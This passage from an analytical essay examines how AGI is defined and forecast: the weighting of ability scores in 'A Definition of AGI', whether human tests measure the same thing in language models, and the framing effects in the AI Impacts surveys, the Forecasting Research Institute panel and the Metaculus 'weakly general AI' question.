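*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a human standard rather than trying to be neutral between species. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It takes its account of an adult's abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises more than a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which scores rose and fell together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

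The 33 authors, who include Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's developers, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, chose ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10% of the total:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
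| Mathematics | solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip with awkward flight connections | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall what was discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | say which flat pattern folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
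| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | react quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the project still listed scores for only these two models. GPT-5's total score describes one model from the summer of 2025, but many people have quoted it as if it described AI in general.

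Each ability has smaller parts with their own weights. Inferring a rule from examples counts for 4%, while planning counts for 1%, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

### Moving the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their equal weights are only one of many possible configurations. They published the whole profile, so anyone can try other weights. The last column of this table extends a straight line through the scores of GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) to 100%.

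| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning 20% each; the other six share 20% | 39% | 79% | late 2026 |
| Hearing and speed left out; the other eight equal | 30% | 60% | late 2028 |
| All ten equal, as published | 27% | 57% | early 2029 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count as one ability among eight equal ones | 19% | 47% | early 2030 |
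| The three kinds of memory 20% each; the other seven share 40% | 24% | 44% | spring 2032 |

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how one divides the abilities. Treating the three school subjects as one ability lowers GPT-5's score by ten points.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking a simple average of the ten scores, arguing that a mind with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at calculus. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. This gives GPT-5 16% instead of 58%. Strictly, it should give zero, because one of GPT-5's scores is zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times larger, GPT-5's score would double. The harmonic mean, which is lowered even more by low scores, is about 0%. Fourati's own measure averages over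 a range of such rules, from lenient to harsh, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

These rules also measure progress very differently. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from zero to 30% of the human standard, the ordinary average would increase by three points, while the geometric mean would increase from 16% to about 55%. Fourati prefers his own measure partly because its results are close to GPT-5's scores on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because the benchmark tests only a small part of what the ten abilities cover.

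### What 100% would require

Almost none of this affects the date of AGI, however. No ability can earn more than its full marks, so the total reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do, as with the capped scores in the example of abilities A, B and C. The same is true of Fourati's measure and of any average that gives every ability some weight. Four of the five rows in the table must therefore reach 100% on the same day. The row without hearing and speed could reach it earlier because it counts fewer abilities. The straight-line forecasts give different dates because the method is a bad one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, for example, and a straight line through two zeros never reaches 100%.

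The claim that AI is more than halfway to AGI depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

A score of 100% would be hard for a person to reach too. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a degree. One question is to find the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equal to 1. Others concern the Guardian Council in Iran and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Someone who knew all this but couldn't keep a beat would fall short of 100%, and a deaf professor would lose most of the marks for hearing. An AI that scored 100% would therefore already have surpassed most individual adults, at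 least on the listed abilities taken together.

Yet the scale can't show when AI surpasses the best experts. GPT-5 already gets full marks in mathematics, so a system that proved famous conjectures would score no higher. The list also leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

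In one of the working-memory tasks, the examinee has to remember the words "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and give them in alphabetical order. A person who hears the words must keep them in mind while sorting them, but a language model has them in its input the whole time, like a person reading them from a card. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for this part of working memory, but we can't infer from their scores what we would infer from a person's.

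Psychologists call the property in doubt measurement invariance. A test has it if its questions measure the same thing in different groups, such as speakers of two languages. A common model of the score on question *i* is

score = *a* + *b* × ability + error

where *a* reflects how easy the question is and *b* how strongly the score depends on the ability. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same in both groups, for every question. Equally able members of the two groups will then get the same scores on average. If *a* is higher for machines, a machine can match a person's score with less of the ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, and demonstrates with a personality test that it fails between people and language models.

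The clearest failures involve questionnaires. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), earlier researchers gave three models a standard personality questionnaire and found that the models agreed with both statements and their opposites, as if a person claimed to be both outgoing and quiet. The models' answers didn't fall into the five groups that people's answers do, even where the usual consistency check gave good results. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-taking tests to 56 models. A tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option, regardless of the question, explained 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of those between people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues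 (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views, and found that the scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, with some correlations even negative.

Tests of ability, unlike personality questionnaires, have right answers, so a model can't do well on them by agreeing with everything. The evidence on these tests is thinner and more mixed. If an exam measured the same thing in people and models, the questions that are hard for people should be hard for models too. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies that used models as stand-ins for students. The models often kept much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varied widely between subjects and tests. On 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil, ten models consistently underestimated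 the difficulty. In Haznitrama and colleagues' experiment with Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning, people did better with pictures and models did better with text, which looks like a plain failure of invariance.

IQ tests have an older version of the problem. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to test their programs on IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that a small program built around the few formats of IQ questions had already scored reasonably well. Human tests assume that the examinee isn't just a collection of algorithms for answering common IQ questions, which is true of any person, and even of an ape, but may be false of a computer. Legg and Hutter had made the same criticism in 2007.

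Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by defining AGI by tasks rather than by particular sets of questions, and by telling examiners to rephrase questions or use new ones, which would defeat a program that had only learned the format. It still matters whether a machine does the tasks as people do, because the list is supposed to represent an adult's whole range of thinking, not just those tasks, and in people it does so because the abilities are correlated. Factor analysis also detects only abilities on which people differ. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would not show up in the correlations, so a machine could lack it and still score 100%.

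### What is left to choose

Once someone fixes a reference machine, Legg and Hutter's formula specifies the tasks, the margin and the judge. All computable environments count, any difference in score is enough, and the formula determines the scores, although nobody can calculate them fully. If someone also decides which person's score AI has to beat, AI either surpasses it on a definite date or never does. But the weights given to the tasks, which Kelly's critics might hope to get from mathematics, depend on the choice of machine. Defenders could agree on a machine by convention, as people did with the Greenwich meridian. Unlike moving the meridian, however, which doesn't affect which of two ships is ahead, changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

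*A Definition of AGI* specifies the people and most of the tasks, and its weights don't affect the date. The important choices are the list of abilities and the pass mark for each. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its list beforehand, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient selection of abilities. The 2026 paper also distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed before the dispute about AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the results. It notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on someone to prompt it at each step.

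Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade systems themselves and publish their own estimates, which others may or may not find reasonable. Graders are most likely to disagree about memory storage. Suppose an assistant writes notes to a file every evening and reads them the next morning so it can answer questions about the previous day. Hendrycks and colleagues regard similar workarounds, such as very long inputs and search tools, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well. A grader who agreed with Legg and Hutter could give the assistant the full 10% for storage, while one who agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues could give it nothing, so the two might date AGI years apart.

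## The survey of AI researchers: two wordings, dates 69 years apart

Some forecasting questions don't need a scale of intelligence. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to beat human workers at every task, on both quality and cost, so nobody has to decide how much each task counts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047. Other researchers in the same survey answered a differently worded question about what looks like the same event, and they gave it an even chance of happening by 2116.

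AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for answering questions that took about 16 minutes. They kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting people with strong views. Of the people they contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in 2025.

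### How the answers became dates

Each person saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. The HLMI date comes from 1,714 people's answers. Another 774 answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), which applies the same standard to every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a juror.

The format was random too. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave its chance of happening within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50 years, for FAOL). Either way, each person supplied three points, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that person *i*'s curve gives the event by year *t*, the combined forecast from *N* people is

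*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

and the published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

The survey team averaged probabilities instead of years because very large answers would have dominated an average of years. Some people wrote "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that, among people who gave a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years away.

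AI Impacts had asked both questions in 2016 and 2022 as well:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so those dates are rough, but sampling error doesn't explain a gap that appears three times. The gap is much smaller for the 10% dates, at 10 to 21 years.

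### Why the dates should be close

If machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, no part of the surgeon's job seems to be left for a person. The same goes for every other occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, and could arrive earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. But the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while Adamczewski calculates that the chance of FAOL, with forecasts combined in the same way, doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

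A single occupation is enough to produce the puzzle, so it doesn't depend on the word "all" in "all occupations". Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the 2016 answers by where respondents studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, but the automation of AI researchers in 109. They also expected the automation of *all* occupations in 104 years, five years before AI researchers, who are included in that total. With so few answers, the five-year difference is probably noise, but the 79-year gap between HLMI and the automation of AI researchers is harder to dismiss.

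### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap", and they mention several possibilities.

One difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. FAOL respondents may have allowed for a war or some other catastrophe. But to lower the chance of full automation by 2047 from 50% to below 20%, they would have had to think such a disruption more than 60% likely by then, even if it ruled out full automation. That much pessimism seems unlikely, because more than two-thirds of the people in the survey thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

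Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey's results count against this as a full explanation. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, and of folding laundry as well as a shop employee within ten. Physical work could explain the whole 69-year gap only if the remaining physical jobs were vastly harder than these.

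People may also have ignored the instruction about adoption and estimated when machines would actually take over every job. Some indirect evidence suggests that they read the FAOL question in more than one way. Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that individual respondents' curves gave for 2080 and 2100. The FAOL probabilities formed two big clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, but the HLMI probabilities did not. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so both groups should have contained about the same mix of optimists and sceptics. The extra polarisation probably came from the wording, although we can't tell from the clusters which readings people had in mind.

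Perhaps a job is more than the tasks that make it up. A nurse has to notice that a patient needs something before anyone has described it as a task. If "task" means work that somebody has already defined and assigned, machines could do every task and still be unable to do the nurse's job. The HLMI definition doesn't limit tasks in this way, so noticing what needs doing could count as one. But the narrower reading is natural enough, and people who adopted it were forecasting an earlier event.

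I find the order of the questions more persuasive than any of these.

The FAOL respondents had just considered four jobs and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many were presumably thinking of work much like their own. Both HLMI and FAOL require machines to handle the hardest case, but only the FAOL respondents had been prompted to look for it. Someone who pictures ordinary tasks when reading "every task" will give too early a date. This would also explain the late dates for automating AI research, a demanding job that respondents knew well. If this explanation is right, 2116 is the more considered answer, although people may overrate the difficulty of their own work. One could test the idea by asking HLMI respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before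 they give a date.

### Years or probabilities

Whatever people took "task" to mean, they also gave different answers depending on the format. HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 17 years according to people who gave years, but within 34 according to people who gave probabilities. The medians that Adamczewski reports show the effect before any curve-fitting:

| Question | Years until an even chance | Chance within a fixed number of years |
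|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Here both groups were given the same definition, so they were forecasting the same event. Grace and colleagues had already found this effect in every forecasting question of the 2016 survey. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, and the published dates give both equal weight.

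So a difference of 17 years can arise even when it is clear what is being forecast. That isn't very surprising when people have 15 minutes for the whole survey. Most had probably never worked out a probability for HLMI before and had to make one up on the spot.

### Unstable answers and unclear questions

A small change of wording moved the researchers' date by 69 years, but that doesn't show that the question is ill posed. The stability condition concerns the correct answer, and people can give very inconsistent answers to a clear question.

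Human extinction is a very clear event, yet estimates of its probability can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave its probability by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the two answers differ by a factor of 750,000. This difference is no reason to think that the meaning of "extinction" is unclear.

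A question can get stable answers and still be unclear. In all three AI Impacts surveys, the median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct", even though reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "broadly correct".

Two tests would help to distinguish a confused forecaster from an unclear question. Researchers could describe an imaginary future in detail, including what machines can do and what they cost, and ask people whether HLMI has arrived in it, which takes no skill at forecasting. If people who accept the same facts still disagree, the question has no unique answer. Researchers could also show each respondent both definitions. If a respondent who gives 2047 for one and 2116 for the other changes a date on noticing the conflict, the original answers were a mistake. If the respondent keeps both dates and can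 describe what machines will still be unable to do in 2080, the dates are forecasts of two different events, and each question may be well posed.

Without such evidence, we learn more from the survey about the forecasters than about the question. The format effect certainly comes from the forecasters, and most of the proposed explanations for the larger gap involve them misreading the definitions or not thinking hard enough about them. Only the ambiguity of "task" would be a fault in the question, and adding a sentence or two to the definition could remove it.

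Grace and colleagues themselves say that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording greatly affect the answers, even combining them doesn't give an accurate guide. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Sarma and colleagues add that no expert can have a track record of predicting AGI.

### One headline date

Most people who cite the survey don't mention that it produced two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited it and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and the seventh gave both. When the journal version came out, PYMNTS also used the earlier date in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

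Adamczewski's remedy is to pool the answers to both questions with equal weight. With the median instead of the mean, the pooled forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops readers from picking whichever date they like, but if HLMI and FAOL are different events, it doesn't make sense and 2073 isn't a forecast of either.

The pooled curve also hides wide disagreement. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%. Adamczewski notes that, because the answers depend so much on wording, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. It seems right to place the fault in the opinions rather than the question, since a person can lack a settled opinion about a question that has a definite answer.

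### Votes reported as probabilities

In 2025, the report on a different survey described a question that the survey had not asked. The survey was the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, do years of research in days or weeks, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The institute announced in November that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

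But as Bouchard pointed out, the panelists were asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their answers were forecasts of vote share, not the probability of each scenario. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. The expert could reasonably give either figure, but readers wanted to know the 20%.

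A LEAP report author defended the unusual question on the forum where Bouchard had posted the criticism. Asking about the panel's future verdict lets the institute reward accurate forecasters, which it couldn't easily do if nobody was responsible for deciding which scenario came true. This is a good reason for asking the question, though not for reporting the answers as probabilities. By 2 December, the institute had corrected its report, keeping the 23% figure but describing it as the share of panelists that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario.

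Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, and might have led people to expect too much. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This disagreement comes closer to showing that a question is unclear, because it is about the present rather than the future. But the two sides may just have disagreed about what AI could do in 2025.

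### The dates from 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. More recent forecast dates come from LEAP, whose panelists answered a new question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

This time the question did ask for a probability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they would expect this, if it happens. The system has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

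- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a majority before 2100 and, assuming it happens by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and expected it in 2047. Under the same assumption, the median expert answers were a 25% chance before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast and include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

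The new definition sets a lower bar than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, lets machines do worse than people on a tenth of the tasks in each job, and allows them to cost more than a person. Yet its date, 2050, is three years later than the 2047 date given for HLMI in 2023, although the lower bar and two and a half years of rapid progress would both suggest an earlier one. This isn't a contradiction like the one between HLMI and FAOL, because the panel includes economists and policy experts as well as AI researchers and may be slow to agree that AGI exists. But these differences mean that nobody can tell from the two dates whether experts have become more or less optimistic.

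Even the institute's own article defines AGI inconsistently. In a footnote, AGI must outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

The same panelists also forecast a result they could check much sooner. The research organisation METR estimates the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI models can complete at least 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

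The AGI question can have its own check before 2050. In each new wave, the institute could ask panelists what they think current systems can do and whether AGI, as the institute defines it, exists yet. If panelists agreed about what the systems can do but not about whether they are AGI, the definition would still be too vague, and the date when a majority first said AGI existed would depend partly on who was on the panel.

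## The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI

One can list the tests a system has to pass instead of asking a panel whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In January 2020, Metaculus opened a question that defined AGI by four tests, and about 1,800 people have since forecast when a system will pass them all. Anthony, the user who wrote the question, said in its original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, that AGI was rather difficult to define precisely. He wanted a definition linked to established benchmarks, and thought this one set a somewhat lower bar than an existing question about machines matching people.

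The question now has a more modest title and is about the first "weakly general AI system", but its criteria have not changed. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces them.

### Four tests for one system

According to the question, a typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the list:

- **Conversation:** reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
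- **Pronouns:** score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret.
- **School mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
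- **A video game:** learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, with the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

A single system has to do all four. In 2020 a team could have combined a chatbot, a mathematics program and a game player and called the result general, and Anthony wanted to rule that out. So the system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays a game.

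These rules specify the system, the people, the tasks and the pass marks in much more detail than "When will AI surpass human intelligence?" does. Developers can settle the question with a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria. The rules also provide for disputes, which Anthony and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

### Three out of four

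Blockchain News reports that on 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only Montezuma's Revenge. But the question requires a single model to pass all four. A newer model can presumably pass the tests that the older ones did, but someone would still have to check.

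The Winograd result is also doubtful for the model Mollick named. In the Winograd schema "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 got just under 90% of the original schemas right, but only about 78% on Winogrande, the larger and harder set that the question gives as an example. GPT-4 got 87.5% on Winogrande three years later. Other models have since passed 90%, so this test is unlikely to delay the question's resolution.

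GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, far above the 600 that put a student at the 75th percentile in 2016. But the question also limits the training data to ten SAT exams, and a strict reading of that limit might disqualify every leading model. The limit was a sensible precaution in 2020 against a program that had memorised the exam. Companies now train language models on much of the public web, which presumably contains more than ten SAT exams, and they seldom list their training data.

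The Turing test criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that stopped being held after 2019, before any program had won the silver medal. Another Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". Anthony's question only requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so it can still be resolved without the contest, but somebody has to decide which experiments are similar enough. Mollick considered the San Diego games with GPT-4.5 similar enough.

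*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this would be the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can learn what gives a machine away, while an old SAT exam stays the same. If Mollick's count is right, the game turned out to be harder. But the San Diego interrogators were students and online workers, and experienced judges might have caught GPT-4.5 more often. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* gave it a 60% chance before the question closed.

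### An Atari game from 1984

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make many correct moves in a row to reach the first key and score any points, so a program that learns by trial and error may play for a long time without a reward to learn from. When Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed in August 2018, forecasters' estimate was June 2019, less than a year away. Anthony's limit of 100 hours makes the task harder, since it excludes programs that need years of simulated practice.

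Current models learn unfamiliar games much faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games they have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model turned what it saw into logical rules about how each game worked.

GPT-6 Astra also played through the 3D puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That run wouldn't have met Anthony's conditions, because he allows only visual input and the model received the player's position as well as screenshots. The software also paused the game while the model was thinking. It's unclear whether his rules permit this, since "the equivalent of" 100 hours of play could mean 100 hours on the game's own clock. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast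 who ran the experiment, warned against treating it as a benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra or a newer model could probably learn Montezuma's Revenge within the limit. But no developer seems to have published a run that meets the conditions, let alone one system's results on all four tests. Metaculus still listed the question as open in the second half of 2026. It appears to remain open in December, with no ruling from Anthony and his two experts.

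### How the date moved

In early 2020 the median forecast was about 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes how the median then fell by decades. The later dates come from the question's page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and from Metaculus' lists of questions. The companion question about "general" AI has stricter requirements.

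| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | Years away | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | | The Decoder |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | about 20 | | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | about 3 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 2.7 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | Anthony |
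| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | about 1 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The move from October 2027 to June 2028 is puzzling because AI improved a great deal in those eight months. Perhaps forecasters were now predicting whether anyone would bother to run the tests, or how Anthony and his experts would rule, rather than what AI could do.

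The passing of time could explain the move just as well. In July 2025 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. A forecaster who agreed with these figures, and learned nothing for the rest of the year except that no system had qualified, would rule out the first 25%. The new median would split the remaining 75% in half, so it would fall where the old forecast reached 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. If the probability is spread evenly between the 50% and 75% dates, that is in November 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was five months earlier than that. A forecaster could therefore have moved the date from 2027 to 2028 without becoming more pessimistic about AI or about the people running the question.

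Other forecasts do suggest that something besides ability was delaying the date. In November 2025, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was 29 April 2026. That question requires AI to learn the game in less than 30 minutes, a two-hundredth of the time Anthony allows. Yet the estimated date for passing all four of his tests was about 18 months later. If the game was the only test left, forecasters must have expected trouble with something else, such as the SAT rule or finding someone to do the testing. This is only suggestive, since only 62 people had answered the game question and some of their forecasts may have been old.

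The companion question's date moved four months earlier between October 2025 and June 2026. That shift is hard to explain by growing pessimism about AI, but it is consistent with both of the other explanations, because the companion question had little probability on 2025 or early 2026 to lose.

Later in 2026 both dates moved earlier, by almost ten months for weakly general AI and by more than two years for general AI. Better models would explain this much more easily than a sudden jump in forecasters' confidence that someone would run the tests. Forecasters were probably predicting both AI's abilities and whether the tests would be run, but nobody can tell from the median how much each affected their forecasts.

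Some people did pay attention to the rules. For example, one trader in the Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

### What a delay in testing would do

Suppose a company announces a model in 2026 and someone shows in 2028 that it passes all four tests. The answer is supposed to be the first date on which the system "and its capabilities" are publicly described. That date is 2026 if a general description of the model is enough, but 2028 if the description has to include the four results. A forecaster who expects slow testing should therefore give a later date only on the second reading.

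The possibility that Metaculus will annul the question shouldn't affect the date on either reading. Metaculus annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about AI's skill at making Metaculus forecasts, when the estimate stood at August 2032. Annulled questions don't count toward anyone's score, so forecasters have no reason to choose a later date to allow for annulment. They do have reason to allow for a late or strict ruling, which can make an early forecast wrong.

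### The question about "general" AI

The companion question drops "weakly" and makes the tests harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its rules, says that "at least some humans" can do everything on the list, whereas Anthony's list was for a typical graduate. The Turing test lasts two hours and allows images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour people and to expose the computer.

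The system also has to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Again, the same system has to pass the remaining tests, which are a broad exam covering dozens of subjects and a set of programming problems. Both come from benchmarks that Hendrycks and colleagues developed years before their definition of AGI.

The conversation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) expected an AI to pass a similar test by May 2029, four years before their date for general AI. The model car is a likelier reason for the later date, though delays in testing would matter too.

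The physical task may also help to explain why the forecasts seem to put superintelligent AI before general AI. In the second half of 2026, forecasters expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. A superintelligence could perhaps exist before robotic hardware was good enough for the task. But the order may mean nothing, because different people answered the questions and you can't simply add the medians of two skewed forecasts.

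Even the harder list may not match what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the list AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the answer would be no, although they bet very little money.

### When the tests and the title come apart

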